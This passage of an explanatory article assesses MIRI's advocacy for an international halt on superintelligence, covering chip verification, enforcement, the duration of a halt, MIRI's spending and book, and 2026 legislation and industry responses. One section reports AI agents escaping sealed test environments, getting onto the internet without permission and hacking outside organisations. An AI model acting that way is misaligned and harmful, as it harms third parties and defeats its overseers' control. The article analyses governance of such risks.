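Bourgon thinks governments could start with crude methods, such as inspectors in data centres. These would disrupt legitimate work, because inspectors could not always tell what the chips were doing. He would prefer to build the checks into the chips, so that a rival government could verify what kind of work a chip was doing, or so that a chip would stop working unless someone renewed its licence. He says much of the hardware exists and the hard part is stopping owners from tampering with it. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

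He also argues that AI chips are easier to control than uranium. One company in the Netherlands makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of those chips. This is an advantage, but he goes too far when he says no one would start making their own chips. Scher and colleagues point out that China already has an emerging chip industry.

The challenge inspections have a more serious weakness. They require consensus on the executive council, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but neither could easily threaten to bomb the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. The draft agreement could probably restrain smaller countries, but the United States and China would mostly have to restrain themselves. Each would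 do so only if it feared superintelligence even in its own hands. Bourgon makes that case to policymakers, telling them that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control".

### Does a halt need a police state?

Bourgon accepts that governments could enforce a halt through mass surveillance, but says he would not want to live in that world. He hopes a taboo could help enforce one. Tens of thousands of scientists could alter human genes in ways that children would inherit, he says, but very few do, because they would lose their funding and their colleagues would shun them. So he does not think enforcement has to catch everyone.

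That is hard to reconcile with the draft agreement, whose commentary says that nobody anywhere may build a superintelligence "even once". A taboo that fails occasionally may be good enough for gene editing, but not for a technology that could kill everyone. Bourgon's argument works only while dangerous AI requires a large data centre, because a lone rule-breaker can't do much without one.

The chip rules would hardly affect ordinary people, because few own $500,000 worth of AI chips. The research rules are more intrusive. Officials could interview AI researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 researchers between them. They admit that governments could abuse such powers, but reply that the current race could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.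 This may convince people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

### How long could a halt last?

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued after the agreement took effect, the time until a run of 10²² FLOP could match what had once taken 10²⁴ would be

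$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}.$$

Sixteen unregistered chips could then do in 18 days what the agreement was meant to prevent. The technical body could lower the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. For the gap to take 10 years to close, the restrictions would have to slow the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to about 1.6, and for it to take 20 years, to about 1.26.

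Bourgon conceded to Greenberg that someone with a few brilliant ideas might one day build a very powerful system on four desktop computers. He does not expect an agreement to work for 50 years, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can prevent superintelligence forever. He called a halt "kind of a stopgap" that might last "something like 10 or 20 years", during which people would have to solve the remaining problems. In 2023, however, he had told US senators that alignment might take several generations of research, in which case the halt could easily end before the research is finished.

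The draft agreement also relies on an outdated assumption. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and mostly leave the use of existing models alone. They warned that this would change once AI could do much of the work of AI development. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so a halt signed now would probably have to restrict the use of existing systems too, which would make it harder to keep Bourgon's promise to leave today's AI alone.

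### Is nuclear arms control a good model?

Bourgon borrows a lot from nuclear treaties but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The world learned about nuclear weapons when they destroyed two cities, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Nuclear technology offered little economic benefit apart from power, so governments had less to lose by limiting it. And once a developer has released an AI model, anyone can copy it.

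The comparison with arms control is most useful for the practical details. Inspectors have worked inside rival states for decades, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits without trusting each other. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it. An AI agreement that held for as long would last longer than Bourgon's 10 or 20 years.

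The record on nuclear proliferation is less encouraging. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many people still consider the treaty a success because far more countries could have acquired them, but by MIRI's standard, a halt on superintelligence with four failures would be worthless.

### How the United States and China might get there

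Bourgon doesn't expect the two governments to sign anything like the draft agreement soon. In May 2026 he told Greenberg about a more gradual route that would begin with regular official talks on AI. An early subject could be models that are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which he said was at least as good as most of the world's experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Chinese companies release their models openly far more often than big American companies do. Both governments could agree to ban open release of the most dangerous models, and each could easily check that the other was complying, since an open release is public.

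After that, they could tell each other about their AI systems and hardware, and give notice of large training runs. They could then start tracking chips and data centres. They would gather the chips into monitored facilities only later, if their fear of losing control grew. As a small precedent, both countries have already said that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

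Starting this way is sensible because each early step would be useful even if the next one never came. But arms-control talks are often slow, and Bourgon told Greenberg that the world probably does not have 10 or 20 years to build up to a full agreement. Governments would also have to concede much less in the early steps than in the later ones. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects statements as evidence that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017, but a government can sincerely want talks and still refuse to let American inspectors into its data centres.

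Bourgon guessed that President Trump had not spent much time on the arguments, and called the wish to dominate AI fairly reasonable for someone who sees its economic and military benefits but not the danger. He thought Trump might change his mind, because Trump likes making deals and an agreement with Xi Jinping to protect the world would be "pretty epic". But Bourgon admitted that he did not know how to get from the present situation to a consensus among world leaders.

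He was more critical of the slow progress on ways to verify how people use AI chips. He thinks the United States needs such verification for its own security, even without a treaty. He had also told the Canadian MPs that he gives American policymakers a hard time for letting Britain's AI Security Institute hire "all the best Americans".

In 2026 MIRI published a policy post by Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the organisation's behalf. Scher notes that MIRI has warned of extinction from superintelligence for more than two decades, but the policy world has learned of the danger only recently.

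Some of the groundwork for a halt also appeals to people with quite different aims. In September 2026, the think tank RAND advised the United States to get a clearer picture of the world's AI compute and to develop technology for verifying possible agreements, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 473*. RAND wants to secure an American advantage while keeping the country's options open, and this technology would make a halt one of those options.

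## What has MIRI's advocacy produced?

Since 2024 MIRI has built two new teams, helped make its leaders' book a bestseller and taken its case to members of Congress, but no government has agreed to a halt. MIRI wants people to understand the danger and respond adequately. "The end goal is not media coverage," MIRI (2025) wrote in a fundraising appeal that December.

### Where the money went

At the end of 2022 MIRI had 11 people on its payroll, according to a forum post by Roko (2024). It spent much of 2024 hiring for the new communications team and the Technical Governance Team. It had been cutting its alignment research since late 2020 but kept some of it. MIRI expected to end 2024 with about $16 million in reserve. A member of the communications team told Roko that the transition was a large part of why MIRI looked quiet from outside that year.

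The shift didn't show up in MIRI's spending until 2025, a year later than one might expect. Research still made up half of spending in 2024, but in 2025 outreach made up half and research less than a quarter, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outreach | $1.76 million (27%) | $3.80 million (50%) |
| Research | $3.25 million (50%) | $1.76 million (23%) |
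| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million (23%) | $2.09 million (27%) |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so the table doesn't show how much alignment research is left. In its appeal, MIRI called it "a small amount". The table does suggest that MIRI now spends more on communications, which Bourgon had described as support for policy, than on policy itself.

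The governance team has produced most of the work that a government could use directly. Besides the draft agreement, it compared four ways for the world to handle advanced AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It took part in working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI companies. In late 2025 one of its researchers, Aaron Scher, spoke about verification to a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General. In *Import AI 421*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told his readers about the team's paper on the technical tools for slowing or stopping AI.

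### The book

MIRI's biggest project was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Bourgon's estimates are less certain, but MIRI put a lot of effort into the book. In its July 2025 newsletter, MIRI promised online events to people who ordered early and invited designers to compete to make advertisements. MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising in 2025, up from $250 in 2024.

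The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2026) later told supporters that the book might not have made the list without their help, so the ranking partly reflects MIRI's success in mobilising people who already agreed with it. The publisher advertises the ranking but gives no sales figure. MIRI took in $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025 and said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

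The New Yorker and the Guardian listed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among the best books of the year. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, as well as Steve Bannon and Whoopi Goldberg. MIRI acknowledged that journalists often either hailed the book or dismissed it. Kraus (2025), reviewing it for Lawfare, thought its argument depended on three unsettled questions. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a video about the book and, in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, linked to several critiques, including "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

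MIRI still had a money problem after the book's success. Its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, although more than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled.

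### What MIRI did with its larger team

By March 2026, MIRI's communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), introduced a channel that posts daily AI news and commentary. MIRI also began writing short memos for policymakers, including one on an OpenAI model's solution to a famous math problem and another on whether people could simply shut down a rogue AI agent.

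MIRI also promoted the documentary *The AI Doc*. Two of its staff appear in the film, but MIRI had no part in making it. It urged supporters to fill theatres on the opening weekend, said it might help pay for people to buy out screenings, and wrote a Q&A for viewers new to the subject. The film sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. That is good for a documentary, but MIRI admitted it had not reached "a critical mass".

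Bourgon contributed mostly by talking to policymakers, a job he shared with Soares and the governance researchers. He also appeared on Fox News to connect Anthropic's Mythos model to wider concerns about advanced AI.

### Did it change anyone's mind?

MIRI says millions of people have viewed interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares, but it is much harder to tell how many came to support a halt. AI News' *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* cites polling in which most Americans favoured slow, heavily regulated or paused development of advanced AI, but such polls can't separate MIRI's influence from that of everything else people hear about AI. MIRI also mentions a survey taken before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard, though people who choose to attend a book talk are not typical voters.

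In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI said it still needed to hire, among others, someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work. By then it had spent most of a $3.8 million outreach budget, apparently without anyone dedicated to measuring what the spending achieved.

### What legislators did

MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but did not name them. The clearest public case is Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, who held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026 and cited it a month later when he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI welcomed this but said a domestic law would not be enough.

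In early 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers in briefing Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, on superintelligence. On 30 April he hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI, where he called for countries to cooperate as they had on nuclear weapons. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

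The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. This is the closest any legislation in Congress has come to what MIRI wants, and the briefing makes it plausible that MIRI had some influence on it. However, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the two sponsors justify the bill with recent AI incidents and the companies' broken promises, and do not mention MIRI.

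The bill also has a drafting problem that MIRI's draft agreement avoids. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale arguably meet that definition, so a court might apply the ban to AI that MIRI would leave in use.

The bill has little chance of passing for now. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Republican Congress was struggling to agree on much weaker rules and that Trump was resisting calls for more oversight.

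Abroad, Bourgon was invited to testify in Ottawa and Scher to speak at the UN, but these invitations don't show that either body decided to act. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Official talks are the first step on Bourgon's gradual route to a halt, but there is no sign that MIRI brought this dialogue about.

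### What moved the industry in 2026

AI companies changed their tone more than governments did, probably mainly because of events inside the companies. Over the summer, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had got onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts.

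On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of several leading companies. Clark introduced the letter with the words "After the warning shots come the pleas".

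On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The day before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Within days, Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged more government oversight that month.

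Coxon said little that MIRI hadn't said for years, but he had spent three years training models at the two companies. His post had 169 million views when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it a week later in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. MIRI said the interviews about its book had reached "millions". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon turned this into an avalanche.

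In an autumn post titled "Meeting the moment", MIRI said that the global conversation on AI had begun, and mentioned Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the rogue AI incidents.

Other groups were campaigning too. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* campaign asks governments to prohibit superintelligence, and by December 2025 scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued for a ban in TIME on the day Sanders unveiled the text of his bill. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety and runs a campaign called "Protect What's Human".

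MIRI probably deserves some credit for the ideas people used to make sense of the incidents. Many AI researchers had known Yudkowsky's arguments for years, and without them an escaped agent might have looked like an ordinary security failure. But most of this influence would predate MIRI's turn to advocacy, so it is weak evidence of what the new strategy achieved. Public evidence suggests that the strategy helped bring a proposed ban to the attention of a few legislators and contributed at most slightly to the companies' calls for a slowdown.

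### A slowdown is not a halt

The 2026 proposals differ a lot in what they would stop. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan listed in the table as "verified slowdown".

| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet; the signatories want the means to slow down | Frontier development |
| Verified slowdown under a US-China deal | The race to build superintelligence as fast as possible | Slow, monitored progress toward superintelligence, perhaps over a decade |
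| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI development until there are rules | Advanced AI that the new agency approves |
| MIRI's halt | Training of more capable general AI worldwide | Use of existing AI and work on specialised tools |

The letter comes closest to Bourgon's fallback, the off switch, because tools for pacing AI development could also help governments stop it. In June Anthropic had likewise said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. MIRI responded by asking supporters to press their representatives for a halt.

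But someone who signs the letter may only want time to build superintelligence more carefully. Amodei signed it and still rejects a halt. A slower race might only postpone the disaster if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes. But if a few more years of work would make superintelligence safe, a slowdown could achieve most of what MIRI wants and be much easier to negotiate than a halt.

Some months earlier, Bourgon told Greenberg that he did not think the executives' warnings were hype, since most of them had worried about AI long before they ran AI companies. But he also said that many of these companies seemed to be trying very hard to avoid regulation, which is a reason to be wary of what the executives say.

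### Complaints about the campaign

Some critics think MIRI would do better not to talk about extinction. In the book's online supplement, under *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that various officials in Washington already share their concerns but can't solve the problem unless many more officials, in the United States and elsewhere, get involved. That is a good reason to make the argument in public. Still, MIRI has moved a little toward its critics with AI StopWatch, which also covers jobs, privacy and robots in the hope that readers who don't worry about extinction will become more willing to listen.

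Others doubt that MIRI gets enough done. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets over several years, and thought secrecy was a poor way to raise money from the public. The secrecy complaint applies more to MIRI's old research than to its recent work, most of which is public. The appeal described that year's work and broke down a projected 2026 budget of about $8 million, but it offered little evidence of results beyond MIRI's own impressions and some private praise.

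The most serious objection to MIRI's strategy is that it may take too long. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028, so a pause may have to come within 6 to 12 months. He thinks most non-technical work on AI safety is unlikely to produce results that soon, and would rather press the companies directly or lobby California. He does not name MIRI, but the agreement it seeks between the United States and China is among the slowest plans proposed.

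Bourgon said in 2024 that the groundwork should be ready when a shock changes people's minds. The shock came in the summer of 2026. MIRI had a draft agreement by then, but six months earlier it had written that it was "only just beginning" to work out specifics, such as which laws Congress could pass next.
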